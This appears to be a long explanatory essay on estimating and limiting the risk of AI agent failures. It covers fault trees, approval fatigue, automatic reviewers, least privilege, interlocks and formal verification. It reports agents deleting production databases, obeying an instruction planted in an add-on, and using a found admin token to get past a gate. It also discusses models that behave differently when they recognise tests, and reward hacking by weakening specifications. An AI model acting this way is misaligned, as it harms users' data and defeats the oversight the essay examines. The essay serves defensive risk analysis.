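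Another AI model judged which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, and the true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000, false alarms will outnumber the harmful answers by about ten to one. An accurate estimate also requires the unsafe version to misbehave in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally causes a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low.

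Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst wording. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be nearly useless for another.

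They then used the estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of nearly every request appeared in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the worst cases among new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting them among new requests.

The method needs access to the model's internals, which the hotel doesn't have. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before they reply. They show how to extend the calculation to conversations by multiplying the weights from every turn. If an agent's run has several hundred steps, the product could vary so much between samples that a few of them would dominate the estimate.

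### Fault trees and expert judgement

Both methods examine only the model, but an accident also depends on permissions, approvals and backups. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into smaller events and combines their probabilities. A common tool is the fault tree, which starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. When any one of several events is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. When several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the events are independent.

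A small tree for the permanent loss of all the hotel's bookings might use these invented figures:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent mistakes the bookings for test data and tries to delete them | 2% a year |
| The agent obeys an instruction to delete them, hidden in an email | 1% a year |
| The manager approves the deletion without reading it | 10% per attempt |
| The backup turns out to be unusable | 5% per attempt |

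Either of the first two events starts the accident, so an attempt happens in about 3% of years. The approval and the backup must then both fail, which happens in 0.5% of attempts. The hotel would lose its bookings about once in 6,700 years.

If the agent also finds, in 1% of attempts, a master password that lets it skip the approval and delete the backup, the estimate rises to about once in 2,200 years. Across 10,000 such hotels, that would mean four or five losses a year. The tree can also be used to compare fixes. Halving the manager's careless approvals would reduce the risk by only about a sixth, while removing the password would reduce it by two-thirds. This comparison is often more useful than the total, and it can hold even if the figures are fairly inaccurate.

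Butler and Finelli show how far off an estimate of system failure can be if it wrongly assumes that programs fail independently. They consider three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on every decision. The system fails when at least two are wrong on the same decision. If each program is wrong with probability p and they fail independently, the chance of system failure on each decision is 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a million and the system makes one decision a second, it fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

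In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Three AI models checking the hotel's cancellations might all misread the date "3/4", and similar training data could lead them to share other mistakes. Testing may not reveal these joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure several hundredfold.

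Experts have to estimate the probabilities that nobody has measured, such as the chance that an agent finds and uses a master password. They can also use their knowledge of how a system works. For example, an engineer who notices that the backup and the database share an account can add the password to the tree before any accident happens. However, a tree assigns zero probability to events that nobody thought of. Crane didn't know that his token could delete a volume, so he would have left that event out of a tree for PocketOS.

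Experts may also disagree by large factors. If three of them put the chance of the password being used at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the average is 0.37%, while the median is 0.1%. The highest estimate accounts for nearly all of the average. Reporting only one combined number hides this disagreement.

A developer's good record can give limited support to an expert's confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, someone with no other information should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have about an 8% chance of being unsafe, assuming it resembles the first ten.

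Some safety engineers reject numerical estimates of software failure because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Strigini (2025) gives them some support in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, noting that expensive analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable are often wrong. But in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They wanted analysts to state both a failure rate and their confidence in it. If there is little basis for confidence, people can then learn this before they put the system into service.

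### What Waymo's record can show

There is much better safety data for Waymo's driverless taxis than for office agents. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the taxis were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), from the news site Slashdot, puts the reduction at 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for the taxis, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

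A count of 185 is large enough that chance would change the reduction by only about three percentage points either way. The human figure is less certain because it depends on which drivers and roads Waymo chose for comparison. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans, a smaller but still large reduction. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception to this average.

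This is strong evidence about ordinary injury crashes, because the cars drove on real roads among other people and crashes were common enough to count. But by the 3/n rule, a type of accident that hasn't happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. At that rate, the fleet would have about 11 such accidents in another billion miles. A fault that stopped or misdirected every car in a city at the same moment would be even harder to assess, because it would affect the whole fleet at once instead of arising separately on each mile.

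A driverless car can also take fewer kinds of action than a general agent. It can steer, accelerate and brake, and one car can injure only the people in or near it. An office agent might have one tool that sends emails and another that deletes a company's records, so a long record with the first tool provides little evidence about the second. To make a comparison as good as Waymo's, an agent's operator would need to count the agent's tasks and the harm they caused, and to know how often people cause similar harm when doing the same work.

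### New tools, changed circumstances and recognised tests

An estimate of a failure rate applies only to a particular agent with particular tools. Suppose the hotel's agent has handled 3 million emails without a serious mistake, and the owner then lets it change the codes on guests' doors. Its mistakes may be no more frequent than before, but one of them could now let a stranger into an occupied room. A fault tree can include the new tool, but the old record contains no attempts to change a code, so the probabilities would have to come from experts or new tests.

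The queries an agent receives can change after testing, even if the agent doesn't. Jones and colleagues assumed that queries in service would be more numerous than those in the test but would come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users put models to new uses as the models improve. If a new kind of query is much more likely to get a bad answer, a line fitted to the old queries won't predict its risk. Updates cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this can make a program.

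Every method that relies on testing can fail if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model never deletes records when it recognises a test, but otherwise deletes them in one run out of 100. If it recognises every test, testers will see no deletions even in a billion runs, and the 3/n rule will give a bound that is far too low. The tests would also produce none of the near misses that Jones and colleagues extrapolate from. Importance sampling would correctly estimate how the model behaves in situations that look like tests, but not how it behaves in real use.

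Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to real queries as they arrive. A developer could track how close the worst queries have come to producing a bad answer, and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would catch some changes in how people use the model, and real queries don't look like tests. But the developer still has to run each query through the model many times to estimate its probability of producing a bad answer. For an agent, that means recreating the hotel's emails, calendar and payment system closely enough that the model can't distinguish the copy from the original.

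## Limiting what an agent can do and checking its actions

No practical amount of testing can show that the hotel's agent will never try to delete every booking, but the owner can set up the system so that the attempt fails or someone can restore the bookings. These protections apply in a rough order. The agent first needs a credential that permits the action and a route to the live system. A person or another program may then have to approve the action. If it goes ahead, a delay, a backup or a way to stop the agent can limit the damage.

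### Narrow credentials

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule of least privilege to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who published it in 1975. One way of enforcing it, capability-based security, is older and dates from 1966. On most computers, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it. In a capability system, it starts with none and can use only the files or services that another program gives it. A hotel agent answering one guest's email would receive the ability to change that guest's reservation but could not access any others.

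Peterson, Miller and Duettmann applied this kind of security to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They expected knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly, so confining the first one would protect people only briefly. Once AGIs were at large, only other computer systems would limit them, and those limits would be only as secure as the underlying machines. They thought the techniques of the 1960s and 1970s would mostly be adequate if society could rebuild its software on them, but trillions of dollars' worth of software already rests on foundations that nobody can properly secure. They therefore wanted secure systems to develop alongside the old ones, much as owners strengthen buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They doubted that a disaster would speed this up, because organisations in a panic tend to spend more on familiar methods,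 even ones that have just failed.

Protecting against ordinary defects requires much less rebuilding. A token that could change only web domains would have saved the PocketOS database. Peterson and colleagues' argument matters more for agents that are good at finding security holes, since a narrow credential won't restrain an agent that can break into the system that checks credentials.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much unnecessary authority remains when developers put a protective layer between an agent and its tools. In one of their 97 tasks, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment to 1,200. The harmful call in this task would use the same tool to redirect a different payment to a stranger's account, so a rule that permits or forbids whole tools can't block one call without blocking the other. From such tasks, the researchers built 10,471 test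 calls and checked which ones five protective layers would allow. They weighted the most harmful unnecessary calls, such as irreversible payments to outsiders, 27 times as heavily as an unnecessary file read.

A rule that listed only the tools each task needed let through 36% of the unnecessary authority, weighted by harm. The five layers let through between 8% and 30%. A rule written from the answer key, specifying the exact payment and amount, let through 0.2%, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

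One layer had no effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, while another reduced completion by 35 or 46 percentage points, depending on which model wrote its rules. With the same model, the two layers let through similar amounts of authority, 10% and 11%. Tight permissions therefore don't have to make an agent much less useful, but badly fitted ones can, without making it safer.

The rules can also contain defects, because a model writes them in most of these layers. In the rent task, two layers with the stronger model would have allowed the agent to set the rent to zero. But the percentages depend on a judgment about which actions are unnecessary. For example, allowing the agent to check the account balance before changing a payment counts against a layer, although many owners would be glad if the agent did so.

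### Separate systems and sandboxes

Separating test systems from production protects against an agent that confuses the two. Replit separated them after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. The developer has to maintain a second system with realistic data, and a person or program must eventually move finished work into production. The separation fails if the same credential works on both systems. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a staged demonstration in which a coding agent with access to a production database deleted a table of insurance claims because an add-on it had loaded contained an instruction to do so. The article comes from a company that sells protection against this, but the set-up is plausible.

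A sandbox restricts everything the agent runs. The sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, determines where the agent can write, whether it can use the network and which folders stay protected, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Most programming work fits inside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed permission to leave it.

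Sandboxes take upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that developers have to configure each new ability, and that anything requiring the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The misconfigured security tests show what can happen when that setup goes wrong. A sandbox also can't protect the things an agent is there to change. The hotel could confine its agent to a copy of the calendar, but cancellations eventually have to reach the real one.

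Owners are often tempted to write the boundary into the agent's instructions instead, which takes little effort. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules for coding agents with a gate, a program that refuses certain destructive requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, an agent running a DeepSeek model tried seven times to purge a calendar, using several credentials, including an administrator's token it had found in a backup file, and the gate refused every attempt. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed the boundary in only 4 of 60 runs, so an owner could watch dozens of runs and wrongly conclude that the gate was unnecessary.

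### Human approval

The traditional safeguard for actions that the permissions and sandbox allow is to ask a person. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for safe, routine commands. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

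The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. But they knew they were being evaluated, although not on what. Anthropic was also about to make automatic review the default, so the result suited it. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue. A hotel manager who approves three large refunds a week may do much better than someone answering the fiftieth request of the afternoon.

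The earlier fault tree assumed that the manager would approve a mass deletion 10% of the time, so the hotel would lose all its bookings about once in 6,700 years. If the manager approved mass deletions as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, that would happen about once in 770 years.

Human involvement also declines as work becomes more complicated. In Anthropic's study of its customers' agents, it fell from 87% of tool calls to 67%. A person who has to judge step 140 of 300 may not know what the first 139 steps did. Many users also avoid requests for permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at least once bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.

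People seem to pay attention when there is more to decide. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. The hotel's manager might learn more from one message that says "I am about to delete 412 bookings for next summer" than from 412 separate requests to delete one booking. The agent can also ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not have asked at the right moments.

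### Automatic review

Several companies now have a second AI model decide whether to allow an action. In Claude Code, rules first allow harmless actions such as reading files. The second model then makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on the rest and reasons at greater length only about the actions it flags. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

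Codex works similarly, except that only actions leaving the sandbox go to the reviewer. OpenAI stresses in its documentation that turning the reviewer on gives the agent no additional permissions. In the sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found another way, so a person had to step in only three times.

A reviewer can err by approving an action it should have stopped or by blocking one the user wanted. The table compares the companies' own measurements with an outside test of three products by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

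| Reviewer and test | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real bad actions and 10,000 ordinary ones (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, the dangerous commands shown to testers (Anthropic) | 11% | not measured |
| Codex, invented cases of agents exceeding their instructions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests refused |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
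| Codex, ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 80% | 31% |

The companies' figures look much better than the outside test's, mainly because that test used requests that deliberately left out what the user would have objected to. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tasks but doesn't say that only the user's own files should go. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves the deletion. Of the 143 actions that should have been stopped, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could reliably have known about these rules, although a cautious one could have asked.

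Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the owner, system and project of the files the agent could change. The share of bad actions approved fell to between 8% and 26%, and the share of good actions blocked fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents redid the tasks with the clearer requests, none of the three proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. A stronger reviewing model had not helped two of the products. In the third, the stronger model refused to decide most of the difficult cases, which blocked good and bad actions alike.

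One sentence helped a lot, but the researchers took it from the answer key, whereas a real user has to think of the restriction first. The hotel's owner may well remember to write "cancel only the reservation of the guest who sent the email", but may not think to add that the agent should leave alone next summer's entries that look like tests. Some errors remained even when the rule was clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

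Anthropic found a related weakness in its own reviewer. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The low rate of false alarms matters because most actions are harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates would stop 83 dangerous ones, let 17 through and block about 400 harmless ones. About five out of six blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent can usually continue some other way, but a person who had to look at every block would soon get used to overruling the reviewer.

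Automatic review does well compared with tired humans. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the reviewer approved. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. This second comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer offers no guarantee and doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

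### Delays, backups and stopping the agent

Once an action has passed every check, the remaining protections depend on whether someone can reverse it. The simplest is to delay permanent deletion, as Railway does for 48 hours, so that a mistaken deletion causes an interruption instead of a permanent loss. Owners must pay for the extra storage, and the delay is inconvenient when data must be deleted urgently, such as a guest's card details that have appeared in the wrong file. Some actions, such as confirming bookings, can't be delayed this way, because a hotel that held every confirmation for two days would lose guests to other hotels.

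Other actions are only partly reversible. The hotel can send a second email to correct the first, but the guest has already read the first one. It can recharge a card it refunded by mistake, but the charge may fail.

A backup can repair mistakes that nobody notices until after a delay has expired, if the owner keeps old enough copies. It also has to be stored where the agent's credentials give no access, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Gradual damage is harder to repair. If the agent has been moving stays to the wrong dates for six weeks, last night's backup contains the same errors, and a copy from before they began lacks the bookings made since. Owners also need to practise restoring the data, because otherwise they may not discover that a backup is unusable until they need it.

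The last protection is to stop the agent. Claude Code halts and turns to the user after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it shuts the process down. Codex also stops after repeated refusals. These limits stop an agent that keeps attempting actions the reviewer refuses, but they don't prevent the damage from a single command that deletes everything if the reviewer approves it.

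To stop an agent, a person needs a control that the agent can't switch off, and has to notice the problem in time. AISI shut down its security tests within an hour of noticing a problem, but by then agents had been exceeding their limits for days. Stopping the program may not be enough either. If the hotel's agent has already scheduled 200 refunds with the bank, the owner also has to cancel its access to the bank. A sudden stop can also cause damage. If the agent was halfway through moving a guest's stay, the guest could be left with a cancelled room and no replacement.

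### Checking the calls that matter most

An owner who applied every check to every call would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. One alternative is to check each call in proportion to the harm it could do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a controller that sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, it estimates the probability p that the call is wrong and the consequence c if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The product p × c is the expected harm. The controller then compares the available ways of handling the call:

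cost = (share of errors that remain) × p × c + cost of computing + cost of interrupting a person

Zhang and colleagues' system chooses the cheapest way to handle a call. They assume that running the call directly leaves all errors, an automatic check leaves 42% of them, a sandbox trial 15% and human approval 4%. A sandbox trial is possible only for reversible changes, and human approval is for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse.

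Suppose the hotel's agent proposes three calls, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The values of c here are invented, but the other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Call | c | p × c | Run directly | Automatic check | Sandbox trial | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up free rooms | 0.05 | 0.01 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Move a reservation | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | – |
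| Send £900 to a bank account | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.061** |

The agent looks up the rooms straight away, tests the new reservation on a copy of the calendar and asks the manager about the £900. A controller that used only the chance of error would have treated all three actions alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a computer simulation with 6,000 runs of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. With no checks, 33% of runs contained a seriously harmful error. Concentrating checks on the calls most likely to be wrong lowered this to 14.75%, and CASEL lowered it to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. A simpler rule, which gave the strongest available check to the calls with the highest p × c, did slightly better at 5.82%, but it sent 12.6% of actions to a human, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. Most of the improvement came from matching the check to whether the action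 was reversible; without that, 15.53% of runs contained a seriously harmful error.

The controller can also keep a running total of p × c for the calls it has allowed to run directly, and check further calls more strictly once the total reaches a limit. Adding this rule raised the share of harmful runs to 11.82%. Eight room searches at 0.01 each would reach a limit of 0.08, and the controller would then put its effort into checking the ninth search, which is no more dangerous than the first. Zhang and colleagues leave the running total out of the standard version.

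The results depend heavily on the estimates. The share of harmful runs was 16.6% when the controller's estimates of p were halved and 18.8% when its estimates of c were halved. In both cases the controller underestimated the danger and checked too little, but it still did better than one that used only p. Real errors could be much larger than a factor of two. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only a test system, so an estimate of c based on its beliefs would have been close to zero. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from a fixed severity for each tool, which an owner can set in advance without input from the agent.

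The simulation also uses an assumed effectiveness for each check. Human approval is set to remove 96% of errors, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. With the testers' rate, sending the £900 payment to the manager would give a loss of about 0.21, more than making the payment with no check, and the controller would choose the automatic check. The real rate probably depends on how often the controller asks for approval. A manager who sees one action in twelve may read requests more carefully than someone who sees them all.

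### Granting authority in stages

An owner can also start with close supervision and loosen it as the agent's record grows. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that doctors will review its work in three stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions each day. After that, a doctor reviews a sample once a week.

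The first stage is large enough to reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If clinicians in Utah disagreed with 15%, the increase would almost certainly show up within 100 patients. But by the 3/n rule, 100 patients without a serious error would still be consistent with a rate of 3%. By the end of the second stage, doctors will have reviewed prescriptions for 500 or 600 patients, depending on whether the 500 include the first 100. Even 600 without a serious error would be consistent with a rate of one in 200. If the true rate were one in 10,000, doctors would have only about a 6% chance of seeing a single case before the daily reviews ended.

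The weekly samples add less protection than their number suggests. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The last stage of that trial involves reviewing about 10% of the renewals at random. If Nolla's doctors reviewed the same share, and the system issued 10,000 prescriptions with one serious error among them, there would be a 90% chance that they would not review the error. Even if they did, the patient might already have been using the wrong treatment for days.

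The system's narrow authority is the main protection patients have against rare errors. It can choose only from treatments that doctors have approved in advance, can't prescribe pills, and doesn't handle severe acne. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the reviews estimate p for common errors, while the restrictions keep c small for all errors. A serious mistake is still possible, for instance if the system treats a skin cancer as a blemish, though a doctor looking at the same photograph might miss it too. Following up with patients some months later would detect such cases better than reviewing more prescriptions.

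The renewal trial carries more risk because it covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly across the drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug. Dinsmore describes a stricter arrangement, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This would be much better at finding a defect that affects only one class.

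Early results show why the first stage is useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the trial's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. The doctors worked with Doctronic, the sample was small, and some of the disagreements may have been trivial. But a disagreement rate of 9% is easy to detect with a few hundred patients, and the state can act on it before the system works alone. In both trials, an expansion to stronger drugs would call for a new first stage, because a good record with acne cream is weak evidence that a system can handle insulin safely.

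### Agents that operate machines

Most of these protections get weaker when an agent controls a physical device. Backups are little help, and a robot arm can hit someone before a reviewer finishes reading the command. Such uses are already appearing. In Anthropic's study of its customers' agents, the riskiest groups of tool calls included instructions to move containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether any real chemicals had moved.

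Engineers have long used interlocks, which are separate, much simpler mechanisms that block dangerous actions whatever the main controller does. A drug pump can have a maximum dose that no command can override, and a robot can lose power when somebody opens the gate to its cage. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software instead of hardware interlocks. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six people, and several of them died. Its predecessor had some of the same software faults, but hardware interlocks prevented them from harming patients.

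Interlocks also make reliability easier to prove. The strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a safety function that works continuously to have a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, and an update to the agent's model could invalidate the test record. An interlock with a few parts and one job is far easier to analyse, and it stays the same when the developer changes the model. It is therefore sensible to make the strict reliability claim about the interlock and assume that the agent will sometimes be wrong.

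An interlock can enforce only limits that an engineer can define in advance using measurements such as speed, temperature or dose. The drug pump can block a dose ten times the normal amount, but it can't detect that a normal dose is going to the wrong patient. Tight limits also hinder unusual but legitimate work, and staff who run into them every day will look for ways around them, as Claude Code's users did with permission requests.

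Stopping a machine takes more thought than stopping a program. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, resetting the stop button must not by itself restart the machine, so someone has to decide to start it again. This works for machines that are harmless when still, but a driverless car that halts in a motorway lane, or a ventilator that switches off, may be more dangerous stopped than running. Designers of these devices have to provide a safe fallback that works without the agent, such as pulling over or continuing at a fixed setting.

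Power grids have all these difficulties. Peterson and colleagues cite estimates that a cyber attack on the US grid could cause up to $1 trillion of damage, and that repairs could take months because some of the damage would be physical. They considered more secure grid software by far their most urgent recommendation. They were writing about attackers, but a defective agent with the wrong credential could also send a harmful command to the same equipment.

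## Proof, release decisions and law

The protections around an agent are also software, so they can have defects. Code that holds large refunds for the hotel manager to review fails if it overlooks refunds in euros. Engineers can rule out many such defects in a small program by formal verification. They write a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and prove mathematically that the program meets it. A computer checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, including one that would turn up once in a billion runs and that testers might never try.

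### What it took to prove a kernel correct

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to memory and hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code can never do anything ruled out by its specification of about 4,900 lines. The code therefore can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or suffer a buffer overflow. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and the proof work found another 144. The kernel uses capability-based security, and later proofs showed that a program without the right capability can't change or read another program's data.

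The proof by Klein and colleagues assumes that the hardware works as documented, that the compiler translates C correctly, and that the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code contain no mistakes. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors by checking the translated program directly. The hardware assumption is harder to remove. In 2018, security researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read a kernel's memory, and a proof about C code does not protect against such flaws.

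The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 to design and write the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into reusable tools and methods, so Klein and colleagues estimated that a second, similar kernel would take about six. Even six person-years was far too much for most software, which changes often.

AI has changed this calculation, because a proof checker rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. A model that invents a fact wastes time but can't get a false theorem accepted, unless the checker has a bug. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that AI would therefore make formal verification mainstream. By 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. That year Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, reported that a colleague had used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression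 library, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

Writing the seL4 specification took only about four person-months, so if AI does the proving, a verified kernel might cost little more than an ordinary one. But people still have to read the specification and agree that it describes what they want. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can reward hack by weakening the specification to make the proof easier.

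### What a proof can cover

An engineer could write the hotel's refund rule as a specification:

for every refund r that the software sends: amount(r) ≤ £200, or the manager approved r

This rule is precise enough for an engineer or an AI to prove that the code obeys it in every case, including refunds in euros once someone has defined the exchange rate. The agent could still split a £900 refund into five refunds of £180, and the proof would remain valid because the mistake is in the rule. The owner could limit each guest's total refunds instead, but no rule of this kind establishes that the guest deserved a refund.

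A verified permission system has the same weakness, since it enforces whatever permissions people set. At PocketOS, such a system could have guaranteed that nobody exceeded the permissions on Crane's token, but those permissions included deleting the database.

*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) also proved properties of small neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that help drones avoid collisions. Such a network takes in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so engineers can specify what it should do across whole ranges of those numbers. Large language models are harder to verify because they are vastly bigger and because nobody has an agreed specification for "this model will do no harm". Such a specification would have to define harm and connect every piece of text the model might write to its effects. An email confirming a guest's cancellation,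 for example, is harmful only if the guest didn't ask to cancel.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to extend proof to such cases. Their approach needs a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings (the world model) and a statement of which effects are acceptable (the safety specification). A verifier then has to prove that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right. Where certainty is impossible, it can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop the idea.

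For an insulin pump, for example, the world model might describe how patients' blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification might require blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. An AI could propose any schedule of doses, but the pump would accept only a schedule that came with a proof that it met the specification, so nobody would need to understand how the AI had arrived at it.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols in a model, whereas the most serious threats involve living bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need measurements that nobody can take. A proof that a medical pump is safe would not apply to a patient with a condition the model left out.

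A world model can be deliberately cautious, giving a range that contains a patient's true blood sugar instead of predicting the exact value. This works if the range is narrow enough that some doses are acceptable for every value in it. The possible consequences of an email are so varied that a cautious verifier would have to block nearly all emails, while a verifier with a less cautious model might miss the harmful ones. The programme therefore looks much more promising for insulin pumps and power grids than for general office agents, which companies are already selling.

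### Safety cases

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Many industries use a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators of British offshore platforms submit one to a regulator. A safety case for the hotel's agent might look like this:

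| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will permanently lose all the bookings less than once in 1,000 years |
| Context | This model with these tools, at one hotel |
| Argument | A loss requires a wrong decision, a careless approval and an unusable backup |
| Evidence | Records of approvals and monthly tests of the backup |
| Assumption | The agent can't reach a password that lets it skip the approval |

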